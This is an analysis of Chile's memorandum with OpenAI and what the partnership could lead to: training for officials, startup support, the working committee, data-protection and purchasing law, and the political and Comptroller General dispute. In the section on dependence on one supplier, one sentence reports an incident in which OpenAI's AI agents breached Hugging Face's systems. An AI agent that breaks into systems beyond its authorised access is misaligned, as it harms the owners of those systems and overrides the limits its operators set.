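As a research funder, the ministry might start by using AI to check whether grant applications are complete, answer applicants' questions or summarise researchers' reports. These are sensible places to begin, because a mistake in a summary usually does less harm than a mistake in a hospital. They still carry some risk, because grant applications contain unpublished ideas that scientists may not want to share with an outside company. Ranking applications with AI would be a much bigger step than checking them for missing pages.

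The objective of supporting the ministry's technological infrastructure probably belongs here too, though it is vague. It could mean providing computing power, improving security or helping to modernise old systems. OpenAI has not committed to any infrastructure in Chile, so the support would most likely be services that run on computers elsewhere.

The training is meant to be practical and to fit each official's job. CNN Chile reports that it may cover using AI tools effectively, checking their results, protecting sensitive information and human supervision. These topics are optional, so a course only on writing good instructions for ChatGPT would still fit the description.

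The optional parts are probably the most valuable, and they vary widely from job to job. Language models sometimes make false statements fluently and confidently, so a ministry lawyer who asks for relevant court rulings has to look up each one, and an analyst who asks for a total has to recalculate it. An official handling complaints might protect sensitive information by removing names, identity numbers and medical details before using a chatbot, or by learning which documents to keep out of it altogether. Human supervision means an official remains responsible for the result and can reject it. This is difficult because a person who has approved a hundred good drafts tends to read the next one less carefully.

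OpenAI knows its products better than anyone in Chile, but it is an awkward choice to teach officials when not to use them. The ministry could have OpenAI teach officials how to use the tools and a Chilean university teach them how to check them. GobLab, which has built tools for assessing the state's automated systems, would be an obvious candidate. Neither CNN Chile nor 24 Horas reports how many officials will be trained, how long the courses will last or when they will start.

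The plan offers startups access to OpenAI's programmes and technology, technical guidance, mentoring, and introductions to public institutions and other bodies. The ministry wants founders to use AI in new businesses and in its priority areas.

The introductions may be worth more than the technology. Any startup can already pay for access to OpenAI's models, but a small company can find it very hard to get a meeting with a hospital or a ministry. So it matters who chooses the companies. If OpenAI introduces only startups that build on its models, the state will mostly meet Chilean suppliers that depend on OpenAI, and OpenAI will earn money whenever one of them makes a sale. The ministry could avoid this by choosing the companies itself and letting them use any model.

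### The products

El Mercurio's article, as reprinted by Grupo de Diarios América, lists ChatGPT Work, Codex, ChatGPT Edu, advanced AI models, and tools for cybersecurity and health. OpenAI and the government will explore introducing tools like these, but Chile has not ordered any.

ChatGPT Work is for workplace tasks. In a ministry these would include drafting letters, summarising long documents and preparing for meetings, so more officials could use it than any of the other products.

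Codex is a tool for programmers. They describe a task, such as fixing a fault in an online form, in ordinary language, and Codex edits the code and can run tests on it. They then review the changes. Codex could help a public body repair old systems that few of its staff still understand. Startups would probably use it too.

ChatGPT Edu is for universities and schools, which can manage accounts for their students and staff. The science ministry deals with universities because it funds their research, but schools are the responsibility of the education ministry, which did not sign the memorandum.

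Programmers can build the "advanced models" into their own software, as the British government did with its chatbot for small businesses. This takes more work than buying accounts for a finished product, but the public body controls what users see and which information the model receives.

Cybersecurity and health products could take many forms. A security tool might search a ministry's code for weaknesses or help staff decide which alerts are urgent. Either task would require access to information about where the ministry's defences are weak, which is some of the most sensitive information a public body has. A health tool might explain how to book an appointment, or it might summarise a patient's history for a doctor, in which case a mistake could injure the patient.

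Because the science ministry does not treat patients or teach pupils, much of the list will matter only if other public bodies take part.

### The working committee and the measures of success

At first, the working committee will consist of OpenAI and the science ministry. CNN Chile reports that the committee should meet monthly to review work plans and priorities, and will decide which public bodies and cases come first. Other public bodies may join as their powers and budgets allow.

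The condition about powers is unavoidable, since the science ministry cannot direct other public bodies. The condition about budgets is more of a problem. It is reasonable because a body that joins may eventually have to pay for a project, but if the committee applies it strictly, well-funded bodies will be favoured over poor ones. A poor hospital service with long queues may gain more from a good tool than a rich regulator would.

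OpenAI will also have a say in which problems the partnership tackles first. Its staff know what the models do well and can warn the ministry against projects that are likely to fail. But the company also has a reason to prefer projects that could lead to large contracts, or that would be hard to move to a competitor. The simplest safeguard would be for OpenAI to advise and the ministry to decide. CNN Chile does not report who decides when the two disagree.

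The partnership has three measures of success: time saved, the quality of the service, and users' satisfaction with it. 24 Horas describes the first as time that people save in their daily lives. On this reading, an official who writes a letter in ten minutes instead of thirty saves time only if the citizen gets an answer sooner, which won't happen if the letter then waits a fortnight for a signature.

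The measures rightly concern results for the public rather than the number of accounts opened or certificates issued, which a company could easily report. But they suit some of the three lines of work better than others. Most Chileans never deal with the science ministry's administration, so its users are mainly researchers and companies that apply for funds. For them, the ministry could count the days between an application and a decision. None of the three measures is much use for judging the startups, for which sales, survival or jobs would be more suitable.

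The measures can also conflict. Checking every statement in a draft takes longer, so a programme that rewarded only time savings would discourage the checking that its own training may teach. Measuring quality as well is supposed to offset this, but quality is much harder to measure than time. A clear and friendly answer can satisfy a reader even if it is wrong, at least until she acts on it. The ministry would need somebody to check a sample of answers against the correct ones.

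Neither CNN Chile nor 24 Horas reports a target or a baseline for any of the measures. The baseline is more urgent because the ministry can set targets later, but it cannot go back and measure how long a service took before the tool arrived.

### Payment, data and confidentiality

The training, advice and early meetings presumably belong to the free first stage, but they still take officials' time. If 1,000 officials each took a two-day course, that would use 2,000 working days, or roughly nine years of one person's work. This could be a very good use of their time, but that much time is a reason to check that the course works before offering it to everyone.

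Having no minimum purchase protects Chile because a public body can try a tool and drop it without paying. It also lets OpenAI set its prices later, when officials may already rely on its products. A public body could ask for a price before a trial begins, without committing to buy, so that it knows whether it can afford the tool before coming to rely on it.

According to CNN Chile, Lincolao says that the agreement does not involve sharing data or contracting services, and that any commercial relationship would go through a competitive tender. In *No hay intercambio de datos* (2026), Constanzo quotes her as blaming part of the controversy on a "lack of understanding" of how such international agreements work.

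The memorandum does not specify any use of state databases, and it leaves the conditions for data processing and information security to future contracts. Cooperativa's *Datos estatales* (2026) reports that the memorandum does not authorise OpenAI to enter state databases. This is consistent with Lincolao's account that signing it gave OpenAI no new right to anyone's records. A later contract could still give OpenAI access to some records, and the memorandum's reference to data processing suggests that the two sides expect such contracts.

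A company can also receive personal data without having access to a database. An official on a training course might paste a citizen's complaint into ChatGPT to practise on something real, and OpenAI's computers would then process any name and illness it mentions. This could easily happen during the free stage, before there is a contract with its own data terms. Unless the two sides write separate rules for trials, the standard conditions of whichever product the official used would presumably apply. In her letter to El Mercurio, Lincolao called data protection a guiding principle of the strategy. A simple way to act on that would be to allow only public or invented material on the courses until the ministry has agreed rules for other material.

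Confidentiality clauses are common in agreements with technology companies, and there are legitimate reasons for one here. OpenAI may want to show the ministry unreleased products, and the ministry may need to explain where its systems are weak. In many memoranda, confidentiality is one of the few binding terms.

If this clause covers only trade secrets and security details, few people outside the partnership will notice it. If it also covers work plans, the choice of projects and trial results, the public could not follow the partnership until somebody signed a contract, and most of the important choices would have been made by then. The ministry could reduce this problem by agreeing with OpenAI to publish the committee's agenda and decisions each month, with the sensitive parts removed.

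### A hypothetical project for a health service

Lincolao has named health as one of the areas where she hopes the agreement will help. A regional health service might therefore propose an assistant that answers patients' questions about appointments and waiting lists at any hour and passes the difficult ones to staff.

The health service would not be on the committee at the start, so someone, perhaps the service itself, the science ministry or OpenAI, would have to propose the idea to it. The committee would first have to decide whether to accept outside proposals and how to rank them. The assistant would compete with projects in the science ministry's own administration, which would affect fewer people but could start sooner because the ministry would not need another body's consent.

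If the committee liked the idea, the health service would have to show that it had the powers and the budget to take part. It has the power to answer its own patients, but no one can say what the assistant would cost until someone decides how many patients it should serve. The health ministry and the secretariat for digital government would have good reason to want a say, and the committee would have to decide whether to invite them.

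The free stage could then begin. OpenAI might train a dozen employees and help them try out an assistant with invented questions and public information, such as opening hours and the rules for waiting lists. The two sides would first have to agree how long the free stage lasts, how many people may use the assistant and who keeps the work when it ends. The health service would also have to record how long patients currently wait for an answer and how often the answer is right. It would need to decide in advance how much better the assistant must do, because almost any result could count as a success if the target were set afterwards.

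A trial of this kind would not involve personal data, but it would leave out what patients most want to know, which is when they will have their operation. To answer that, the assistant would need information from the patient's record. The health service would have to decide whether the benefit justified using the record, and it would need rules for the data before real patients used the assistant. It might reasonably limit the assistant to general information and leave personal questions to its staff.

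The service would also have to choose between a finished product and its own software that sends requests to a model. A Chilean startup from the partnership's third line of work might build the software, perhaps so that the service could replace OpenAI's model with another. This would probably take longer to set up, but it would be worth the delay if the service expected to use the assistant for many years, since prices and models change quickly.

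If the trial went well, the health service would move on to buying a system, through a tender according to Lincolao. OpenAI would enter the tender with knowledge of the project, the staff and the likely requirements that its competitors lacked. The service could narrow this gap by publishing the trial's results and describing what patients need without reference to any company's product. The confidentiality clause might determine whether it could publish the results.

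The health service, not the science ministry, would normally sign the contract and pay. It would have to negotiate the price, the length of the contract and help with moving to another supplier. The contract would also have to settle where the supplier keeps patients' messages, how soon it deletes them, whether it may use them to improve its models, and who is responsible if a patient misses an operation because the assistant gave her the wrong date.

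If OpenAI lost the tender, the health service's employees would still have received their training, but the committee would have to decide whether an assistant running on a competitor's model could remain part of OpenAI for Chile.

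## The dispute in Chile and the Comptroller General's inquiry

Opposition politicians attacked the agreement as soon as OpenAI announced it. On 17 November, El Mostrador reported that they had already turned to the Comptroller General and were demanding explanations about personal data and public money. CNN Chile reported that Gael Yeomans, a deputy who leads former president Boric's left-wing party, the Frente Amplio, accused Lincolao of signing "behind Chile's back" (translated from Spanish). Jaime Araya, an independent deputy allied with the centre-left Party for Democracy, made the complaint that the Comptroller General took up.

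The Comptroller General's letter to the science ministry is dated 18 November, two days after the signing, but most Chileans probably heard of it only around 21 November, when the press reported it. Lincolao defended the agreement in public on 19 November, and her undersecretary, Carolina Rossi, resigned the same day. The minister then made her case at more length in her letter to El Mercurio.

Lincolao stayed in office. On 4 December Kast asked his housing minister, Iván Poduje, to resign. Poduje was the fourth of Kast's original ministers to leave, and CNN Chile's *Del cambio de gabinete más temprano desde 1990* (2026) does not list Lincolao among the four.

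### The ministry's internal crisis

The science ministry was in trouble before the memorandum became publicly known in Chile. At the end of October, the president's office sent in Carolina Calvo, an economic adviser under two earlier presidents, because Lincolao and Rossi had fallen out. Cooperativa's *Gobierno intervino el Ministerio de Ciencia* (2026) describes mutual accusations, distrust and the dismissal of officials. El Mostrador's *La Moneda interviene Ministerio de Ciencia* (2026) also reports a complaint under the Karin Law, Chile's law against workplace harassment.

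On the day Lincolao signed with Altman, the government's spokesman, Gonzalo Arenas, said on television that the ministry had not worked as the government expected. She answered that her colleagues should talk to her before talking to the press, Grupo de Diarios América reports. She also said she had Kast's backing, according to Cooperativa's *Arenas exige mejoras en Ciencia y Lincolao afirma respaldo de Kast* (2026).

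Reports link Rossi's resignation to the staff dismissals, not to OpenAI. According to CNN Chile, she left after weeks of differences with Minister Lincolao over the dismissals, and her predecessor, Rafael Araos, had left in May, also after differences with the minister. Lincolao, however, says that three officials left for reasons specific to each of them and that no wider round of dismissals is under way, according to 24 Horas' *Me veo obligada a dar este detalle* (2026). In CNN Chile's *Ministra Lincolao descarta diferencias con exsubsecretaria Rossi* (2026), she denies having had differences with Rossi and attributes the discomfort to a time of disruption.

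The crisis could still slow the partnership down. The science ministry plans to try AI first in its internal administration, which the undersecretary runs. CNN Chile's *Carolina Calvo asumirá como subrogante* (2026) reports that Calvo is now acting undersecretary. She had been at the ministry for only about three weeks when she took over. The crisis also gave the opposition a reason to attack Lincolao regardless of what she had signed in San Francisco. That motive matters in judging the objections to the agreement, but some of them are good.

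### Personal data

Yeomans sent the most detailed questions, in a formal request to both Lincolao and Rossi. CNN Chile's *Diputada Yeomans (FA) oficia a ministra Lincolao tras acuerdo con OpenAI* (2026) covers the request point by point. The table lists her questions with the answers given by the minister or found in the memorandum.

| Yeomans's question | Answer so far |
|---|---|
| What is the full text, with any annexes? | El Mercurio has quoted parts of it |
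| What has the state committed itself to? | Monthly meetings and confidentiality, but no purchases |
| How did the ministry choose OpenAI? | No procedure reported |
| Will OpenAI have access to databases, personal data or confidential information? | No access to state databases under the memorandum |
| Where would OpenAI store the information? | Left to future contracts |
| Could OpenAI train its models on it? | Left to future contracts |
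| Did anyone assess the risks beforehand? | No answer reported |
| Does the agreement have anything to do with new money for AI computing in the 2027 budget? | No answer reported |

Lincolao's main reply is that there is no exchange of data, because she signed a memorandum and not a purchase agreement. Her reply does not address the questions about storage and training, which concern contracts that do not exist yet. The ministry can already answer the question about a risk assessment, which is whether it made one before 16 November.

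In her letter to El Mercurio, Lincolao went further, writing that adopting AI "cannot mean handing over Chileans' data" (translated from Spanish). Taken literally, this would rule out many of the more useful projects, including any OpenAI assistant that tells patients the dates of their operations. She probably means that OpenAI may not keep the data or use it for its own purposes. If so, it would help to say so, because the two promises would lead to very different contracts.

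El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao, muéstrenos lo que firmó* (2026) argues that signing first and finding out later may work in business, where people risk their own money, but a minister who does it risks everyone's information. The column adds that personal data, unlike a memorandum, have no exit clause. Chile could drop the memorandum next month with little harm, but nobody can take back a medical file once a company has copied it. This is a strong reason to settle the data terms before the first trial with real records, but a weaker reason to object to the memorandum itself, which hands over no records.

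Yeomans also raised the timing of a new data protection law, which was due to take effect on 1 December but which Congress was considering postponing. She argued that the state should not give OpenAI any Chilean's personal data until the law is in force. The ministry could accept this condition without changing the memorandum, and if it really plans no exchange of data in the first stage, the condition would not affect that stage.

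Her budget question concerns 412 million pesos, roughly half a million US dollars, which the government's 2027 budget bill sets aside for a new programme of access to computing for AI. The same bill would cut the science ministry's budget by 6.4 per cent. The memorandum promises OpenAI no money, so the company could receive these funds only through a later purchase. But the memorandum's objectives include exploring support for the ministry's technological infrastructure, and "access to computing" could cover time on a Chilean supercomputer or credits for an American company's models.

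### Secrecy and the minister's powers

Araya's complaint is mostly about the memorandum itself. He told reporters that the agreement exceeds a minister's powers, according to CNN Chile's *Contraloría oficia al Ministerio de Ciencia por acuerdo con OpenAI* (2026). He said Lincolao had dealt directly with a for-profit multinational, rather than with another state, a foundation or a group of countries, and had done so without consulting anyone.

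The last part is wrong if the foreign ministry reviewed and authorised the document, as Lincolao says it did. But her reply does not settle the question of powers, because in Chile a public body may do only what the law allows, and another ministry's approval cannot give it a power it lacks.

On the reported terms, however, Araya's argument about the minister's powers looks fairly weak. He describes her as "contracting" with OpenAI, but the ministry buys nothing under the memorandum. A science ministry also has obvious reasons to cooperate with technology companies, and it would be odd if it could sign a statement of intent with Costa Rica's government but not with a firm. The text's mention of health and education is more delicate, because those areas belong to other ministers. If Lincolao had committed their services to anything, she would have exceeded her authority. She seems to have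 avoided this, because other public bodies are to join only as their own powers and budgets allow.

His argument about secrecy is stronger. When public bodies sign directly with multinationals and skip the usual purchasing process, he said, transparency rules are the least one can expect. In a tender, the state has to publish what it needs, who made an offer and why one company won. The ministry doesn't have to publish any of this for a memorandum, so confidentiality does more harm here than in an ordinary purchase. The confidentiality clause also applies now, before anyone signs a contract.

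Lincolao's statement about the foreign ministry does not help her on this point, since the public learns nothing from one ministry's private review of a text. If the clause is ordinary, the ministry could show that by publishing the text. It would lose very little, since El Mercurio has already quoted from the document.

### The choice of OpenAI

Members of Congress also asked the government to explain why it had chosen OpenAI. Lincolao answered that any commercial relationship would go through a tender.

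The minister's point about tenders is a good answer on how the state would choose a company to sell it a service. But the memorandum has already chosen OpenAI to train officials, advise startups and sit on the working committee. Google and Anthropic also make frontier models, and the minister's reply includes no reason for preferring OpenAI to either of them.

There may be a decent reason for not holding a contest. Ten other countries had accepted the terms of OpenAI's programme for governments, and the programme's first stage is free. Ministries do not usually hold a contest when they receive a free offer. Lincolao could make this argument openly, and it would be much stronger if she offered other companies a similar memorandum.

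Yeomans's objection to the working committee shows why the choice matters even without a purchase. In her view, a supplier on the committee would help define the state's needs before any tender exists. Suppliers' advice is useful, but the ministry will get it from only one of them every month. The objection applies to the memorandum as it stands, although any harm would come later, if competitors faced a tender that closely described OpenAI's product.

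The promise of a tender also has a practical weakness, because Chilean public bodies do not put every small purchase out to tender. The country's tax service, SII, justified buying 11 one-year licences for Google's AI Pro plan without one by saying that a tender would take staff time and money out of proportion to the purchase. It set a ceiling of 6 million pesos, or a few thousand US dollars, for the licences and a second product combined.

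This was a sensible decision, because choosing a subscription shouldn't cost a public agency more than the subscription itself. But OpenAI also sells ChatGPT by the account. If officials ask for the tool they learned to use on a course, their offices might each buy a dozen accounts with little or no competition. The state could then become a large customer of OpenAI without ever having compared it with other suppliers. Lincolao can prevent this only in her own ministry.

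### Dependence on one supplier

Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist who holds Chile's national prize for applied and technological sciences, asked whether the country wants to depend technologically on "a company with so little ethics" (translated from Spanish). He hoped that Congress or other ministries would have an opinion on this. El Mercurio's article, as reprinted by Grupo de Diarios América, then reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, the day of the signing, over alleged safety failures in its models. According to the article, the suit came after a July incident in which the company's AI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

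Baeza-Yates makes two objections, one to OpenAI as a partner and the other about dependence. If OpenAI is an unsuitable partner, the memorandum was a mistake even though it is free and not binding, because a minister who signs with a company lends it some of her government's good name. Contracts and habits can make Chile dependent, but the three-page memorandum cannot, because it commits nobody to use anything.

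Claudia López, another computer scientist, told Cooperativa that those future contracts risk concentrating citizens' information in a single supplier. The risk is easy to miss because each contract may look harmless by itself. A hospital, a school authority and a benefits office could each have good reasons to choose OpenAI and negotiate careful terms, yet the company would still handle three kinds of information about the same family. A single security failure or sharp price rise would then affect all three services at once. Someone would have to track the contracts across the whole state, and the science ministry has no authority to impose a limit.

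Lincolao replied that Chile is working with several partners to strengthen its own capabilities. Having several partners reduces dependence only if one can take over another's work. ElevenLabs makes AI voices, so a ministry that used ChatGPT to draft its letters could not turn to ElevenLabs if OpenAI doubled its prices. The reply would be very convincing only if the ministry had a second supplier of general-purpose models, and it would be better still if public bodies tested both on the same task before choosing.

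The critics, however, may be blaming the memorandum for a choice that Chile had already made. In June 2026 the country's ambassador in Washington signed the Pax Silica Declaration, which set up an American-led alliance on semiconductors, advanced computing and AI. *Dependencia consciente* ("conscious dependence"), an analysis for the Chilean think tank AthenaLab (Amigo, 2026), describes one of the alliance's purposes as reserving access to frontier models for its members. The title fairly describes the position of a small country that wants the most capable models but cannot train them itself. Such a country will depend on foreign companies to some extent, but it can still decide how many to depend on and for which services.

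### The supporters' case

Eduardo Cretton, a deputy from the conservative UDI party, congratulated Lincolao on attracting AI that would make the state more efficient. He said some of her critics would apparently like the state to remain a pedal-powered tank that sends people from office to office without a concrete solution.

The joke is partisan, but it has a serious argument behind it. Most of the objections concern harm that the agreement might do, but the present arrangements do harm every day. Someone who takes a morning off work to ask about a benefit, and has to come back because she went to the wrong counter, loses time, although deputies don't write to the Comptroller General about losses like hers. If AI tools can spare her the second trip, a year of delay also does harm. Cretton's case would be stronger if the partnership had already chosen a service to improve, because one could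 then compare the likely benefit with the risks.

Patricio Cofré, the partner in charge of data and AI at the consulting firm EY, thinks that the most important part of the agreement is its focus on training officials and modernising services. In his view that is where AI turns into simpler procedures and better treatment for the public. This is a better argument than the minister's talk of the big leagues of innovation, since most people meet the state through its forms and queues and not through its technology policy. Cofré says the challenge will be to carry the agreement out with clear rules on data and measurable results. (EY sells advice on AI, so more AI in government would probably be good for its business.)

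Ignacio Orellana, chief executive of the Chilean robotics and AI company Sistemo, says that developing Chilean talent and adopting AI tools will raise productivity, speed up companies' growth and let them bring new products to market much faster, at home and abroad. His argument partly answers the worry about dependence, since a company that makes robots does not need to own a language model and may do better by putting its engineers to work on what it sells. But the argument works best if Chilean firms can switch between models.

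Supporters and critics are closer than the tone of the dispute suggests. Hardly anyone in this debate wants to keep AI out of the Chilean state, but they disagree about whether the minister should have worked out the rules before she signed. Yeomans said in her request that using AI to serve people better can be an advance, which is why she wants clear rules for it. Cofré also wants clear rules. Constanzo reports that Lincolao rejects the idea that innovation conflicts with security and fundamental rights.

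### The Comptroller General's letter

In its letter of 18 November, the Comptroller General's legal division required the science ministry to report on Araya's complaint within ten administrative working days. The ministry's legal department or one of its lawyers must help prepare the report, and the ministry must also send all the documents the Comptroller General's office needs to decide the matter.

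The complaint sets the scope of the inquiry. Araya asked the office to review the agreement's legality, its possible financial implications and its confidentiality provisions. He also asked whether the minister had the power to sign it and what rules would apply to later purchases, according to 24 Horas' *Contraloría oficia a Lincolao por acuerdo con OpenAI y pide antecedentes* (2026). No contracts for such purchases exist yet.

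The letter is a routine first legal step, though La Hora's *GOLPE A LINCOLAO* (2026) presented it as a blow to the minister. It may have been a political blow, coming in the same week as Rossi's resignation. Semanario Local reported an earlier case in which two deputies questioned government spending. The Comptroller General's office wrote to four ministries, gave them the same ten working days and asked for a lawyer's involvement in almost the same words. The office sends such letters to hear the other side before it decides, not because it suspects a ministry of breaking the law. The letter does not suspend the memorandum, so the working committee can meet in the meantime.

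The ten days run from when the office finished processing the letter. The ministry had until 2 December if the office finished on 18 November, or until 4 December if processing took two more days.

The ministry may also have asked for more time, as it has done before. In a 2023 case, when Etcheverry was minister, the Comptroller General granted it an extension. The ministry sent its report in April, and in July it was still adding to it and asking for a hearing. So an answer in early December might not be the ministry's final one.

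### What the office can decide

The Comptroller General can issue a legal opinion, known in Chile as a *dictamen*, which binds ministries and other parts of the administration. The opinion covers only whether an act is legal, so it could answer Araya's question of whether Lincolao had the power to sign. Baeza-Yates's question of whether OpenAI is ethical enough to be Chile's partner is for the government and Congress to decide.

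If the office found the memorandum lawful, Lincolao could carry on and the opposition would lose its main legal argument. The office would still have to judge each later contract on its own terms.

The Comptroller General's office might instead accept the memorandum but limit the confidentiality clause, for example by telling the ministry that the clause cannot override the public's right to request documents. This would probably have more practical effect than anything else the office could do, because people could then request the committee's papers.

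A finding that the minister lacked the power to sign would be more dramatic. The office cannot annul the memorandum, but it can order the ministry to correct the problem. The ministry might then have to begin proceedings to annul its own act and give OpenAI a hearing. It would have little to undo, because the state has bought nothing. But Lincolao also signed with another private company, ElevenLabs, and the finding would surely lead people to ask whether she had the power to do that.

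The office can also decline to give an opinion, or investigate the facts through an audit. In a 2025 dispute over a lithium partnership between Codelco, the state copper company, and the mining firm SQM, it declined to rule because of court proceedings but ordered an audit. An audit of OpenAI for Chile would have little to examine now, but it could become useful once officials begin using the tools.

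None of these outcomes would remove the minister. That would require the president to dismiss her, or the Chamber of Deputies to bring a constitutional accusation and the Senate to uphold it. An opinion would not bind OpenAI either, because the company is not part of the Chilean administration. The ministry could ask the office to reconsider an unfavourable opinion, and anyone affected by it could challenge it in court.

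By 5 December the press had reported neither an answer from the ministry nor a ruling. The ten-day limit applies only to the ministry's answer, and the office may take months to give its opinion.

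## The rules a later contract with OpenAI must meet

Whatever the Comptroller General decides about the memorandum, a Chilean public body that wants to use OpenAI's tools must follow laws that Lincolao and Altman could not set aside. The purchasing law covers only contracts that cost money, so it does not apply to the partnership's free first stage. The data protection rules apply as soon as an official enters information about an identifiable person, even just a name, whether or not the service is free.

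### The postponed data protection law

Chile passed Law 21.719 in 2024 to rewrite its 1999 data protection law. The new law gives people more rights over their data and creates a Personal Data Protection Agency to enforce those rights (Diario Oficial, *Ley núm. 21.719*, 2024).

The law was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, but the agency was not ready. *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales* (Marusic, 2026) reported in August that the agency should have been operating by 1 June, and that associations of large companies wanted a delay because its absence left them without legal certainty. Some preparation was further along, though. *Novedades Nueva Ley Protección de Datos Personales* (Flisfisch and Vilches, 2026) reported that the Comptroller General had cleared a regulation on compliance programmes by early September.

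On 1 September the government sent the Senate a bill to postpone the law until 1 December 2027, according to Carey's *Government Submits Bill Postponing by One Year the Entry into Force* (2026). The Senate later brought the date forward to October. By 18 November, two days after Lincolao signed the memorandum, Congress had approved a postponement to 15 October 2027, as 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026) reports. El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) describes the bill as ready to become law. The government then had less than two weeks to publish it before the new law was due to take effect on 1 December. If it did so in time, the 1999 rules still apply.

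The postponement was meant to give companies, public bodies and the agency more time without changing the law's substantive obligations, according to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026). The bill also enlarges the agency's council from three members to five, and its final version provides for their early appointment. The El Mostrador column *Ley de Datos Personales* (2026) accepts the extra ten and a half months if the government uses them to appoint the council, set up the agency and publish its guidance on time.

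Despite the delay, a two-year contract with OpenAI signed in early 2027 would run mostly under the new law. A sensible public body would therefore write it to meet the new standard from the start.

### The rules until October 2027

Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Ley 19628* (1999) requires anyone who processes personal data to have either the person's express consent or a law that allows it. A public body does not need consent for matters within its own powers. The rules are stricter for health data, which a body may process only if a law allows it, the patient consents, or the body needs the data to decide on or provide health benefits.

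The old law also requires a body that has another organisation process data on its behalf to give that organisation a written mandate setting the conditions of use. An official who pastes a citizen's complaint into a chatbot without such a mandate therefore already has a weak legal basis for doing so, even on a free training course.

The old law's main weakness is enforcement. No specialised agency enforces it, so a person whose data a public body misuses has to discover the misuse and then normally has to go to court.

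### What the new law requires of public bodies

Law 21.719 keeps the state's broad permission to process personal data without consent, provided a public body does so to carry out its legal functions and within its powers. But the body may use the data only for the purposes it collected them for or compatible ones, may process only what it needs, and must delete or anonymise the data when it no longer needs them. For example, a hospital that wanted a summary of a patient's last operation would have trouble justifying sending OpenAI her whole medical history.

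Deleting the name from a document often does not make it anonymous. The law treats people as identifiable if someone could work out who they are by means that could reasonably be used, and it counts data as anonymous only if the anonymization is irreversible. A complaint from the only patient with a rare disease in a small town is still personal data without her name on it. Any course for officials on protecting sensitive information would need to cover this.

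Health data are sensitive data, and processing them normally requires express consent. The exception most useful to a health service covers processing necessary for diagnosis, treatment or managing health services. Summarizing a patient's record to help a doctor treat them could qualify. Using the same record to improve a company's model would be much harder to justify under that exception.

### Suppliers and data sent abroad

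The supplier rules are the most important part of the law for OpenAI. A company that processes data for a public body must follow that body's instructions and may not use the data for anything else. If it does, the law treats it as responsible for the data in its own right, and it shares liability with the public body for any resulting damage.

The contract must state the task, its duration and purpose, the types of data, the groups of people the data concern, and each side's rights and duties. OpenAI needs specific written permission to pass any of the work to another company, which matters because it runs its models partly on computers it doesn't own. When the service ends, OpenAI must delete or return the data.

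These rules largely settle Yeomans's question about training. OpenAI could not train its models on Chileans' data under an ordinary service contract, because training would be a different purpose. A public body could try to write training into the contract, but it would then have to explain how improving a commercial product was compatible with its reason for collecting the data.

If data go abroad, the body must tell the public which country they go to and whether that country protects data adequately. If the country does not, the body must also state whether any guarantees justify the transfer. The new agency is supposed to decide which countries qualify and to publish model contracts for suppliers. Until it does, a ministry's lawyers will have to write the guarantees themselves or accept OpenAI's.

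### OpenAI's standard terms

Under its standard terms in 2025, OpenAI did not by default train its models on data from ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or its API. It could train on conversations from individuals' free and paid accounts unless the user opted out. An official using a personal account at work would therefore have weaker protection than one using a ministry's business account, even though the two accounts would look much the same on screen.

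OpenAI generally kept what customers sent through the API for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and approved some customers for no retention. Administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu could set their own retention periods. Eligible customers could also choose where OpenAI stored their data. The options included the United States, Europe and Japan but no country in Latin America, so a Chilean hospital would have had to send its data abroad.

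A court order can override a standard contractual promise to delete data. In May 2025 an American court hearing a lawsuit by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted until September and covered many users, though not those on ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or the API with no data retention. A Chilean public body could reduce this risk by paying for a product that retains no data, but a contract clause could not eliminate the risk, because a contract does not bind a foreign court.

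OpenAI can also revise its standard terms, so a ministry should copy the terms on training, retention and storage into its own contract instead of referring to a page on the company's website.

### Automated decisions and impact assessments

Law 21.719 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based on automated processing if the decisions have legal effects on them or affect them significantly. The law makes exceptions for contracts, consent and cases that another law provides for. Even then, the person can ask for an explanation, human intervention and a review.

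The Chilean wording is broader than the similar European rule, which refers to decisions based *solely* on automated processing. The Chilean article leaves out the word "solely". If an official approves whatever a model recommends on a disability benefit, the European rule might not apply because a person made the final decision. The Chilean rule would be more likely to cover it.

The law also requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. An assessment is always required for large-scale processing, and for sensitive data that an organisation uses under an exception to consent. The agency's minimum guidance must cover what the organisation plans to do, whether that is necessary and proportionate, the risks, and how the organisation will reduce them.

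But it is uncertain whether either rule applies to the state. The law's text in the Diario Oficial lists the articles that apply to public bodies, and the list omits those on automated decisions and impact assessments. A ministry could argue that Congress left them out on purpose. The counter-argument is that the law makes public bodies "responsible" for the data they process, and the duty to assess falls on whoever is responsible. In any case, public bodies must publish whether they make automated decisions and explain the logic, because the article that requires this is on the list.

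The agency could settle the question once it exists. Until then, a ministry that wants to use OpenAI's tools on sensitive data would do well to make an assessment anyway, because it would cost little compared with the project and would answer one of Yeomans's questions.

### When the state must hold a tender

Under Law 19.886, the public purchasing law, public bodies normally buy through an open tender on ChileCompra's online platform, and they must choose by criteria they announced beforehand. Lincolao's promise of a competitive tender is therefore mostly a promise to follow this rule.

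Congress amended the law in 2023, and several of the alternatives to a tender could suit OpenAI's products:

- For purchases of up to 100 monthly tax units, about 7 million pesos, a body can ask for at least three quotes and choose among them.
- Under a framework agreement, it can order from suppliers that ChileCompra has already selected.
- It can buy directly from one company in listed cases, such as an emergency or when only one supplier exists.
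- An innovation contract can pay for developing something that the market does not yet offer.

The sole-supplier exception matters most here. Only OpenAI makes OpenAI's models, so a ministry that asked for ChatGPT by name could claim that no one else could supply it, though a resale market would weaken that claim. If the ministry asked instead for a tool that summarises documents in Spanish to a given standard, several companies could compete. The 2023 reform also introduced advance publicity for some direct purchases, which gives competitors a chance to object.

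A public body can also consult the market before it writes a tender, by inviting suppliers in general to describe what they can offer. This would be an easy way to offset OpenAI's monthly access to the working committee, because its competitors would be heard too.

ChileCompra already has standard tender documents for data science and AI projects, which it developed with GobLab. They are better suited to projects in which a company builds a model for a particular agency than to subscriptions to a finished product. The Secretaría de Gobierno Digital's guide to implementing the new personal data law, *Guía práctica implementación nueva ley datos personales*, includes a model annex that a public body can attach to any purchase involving personal data.

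### Confidentiality and public records

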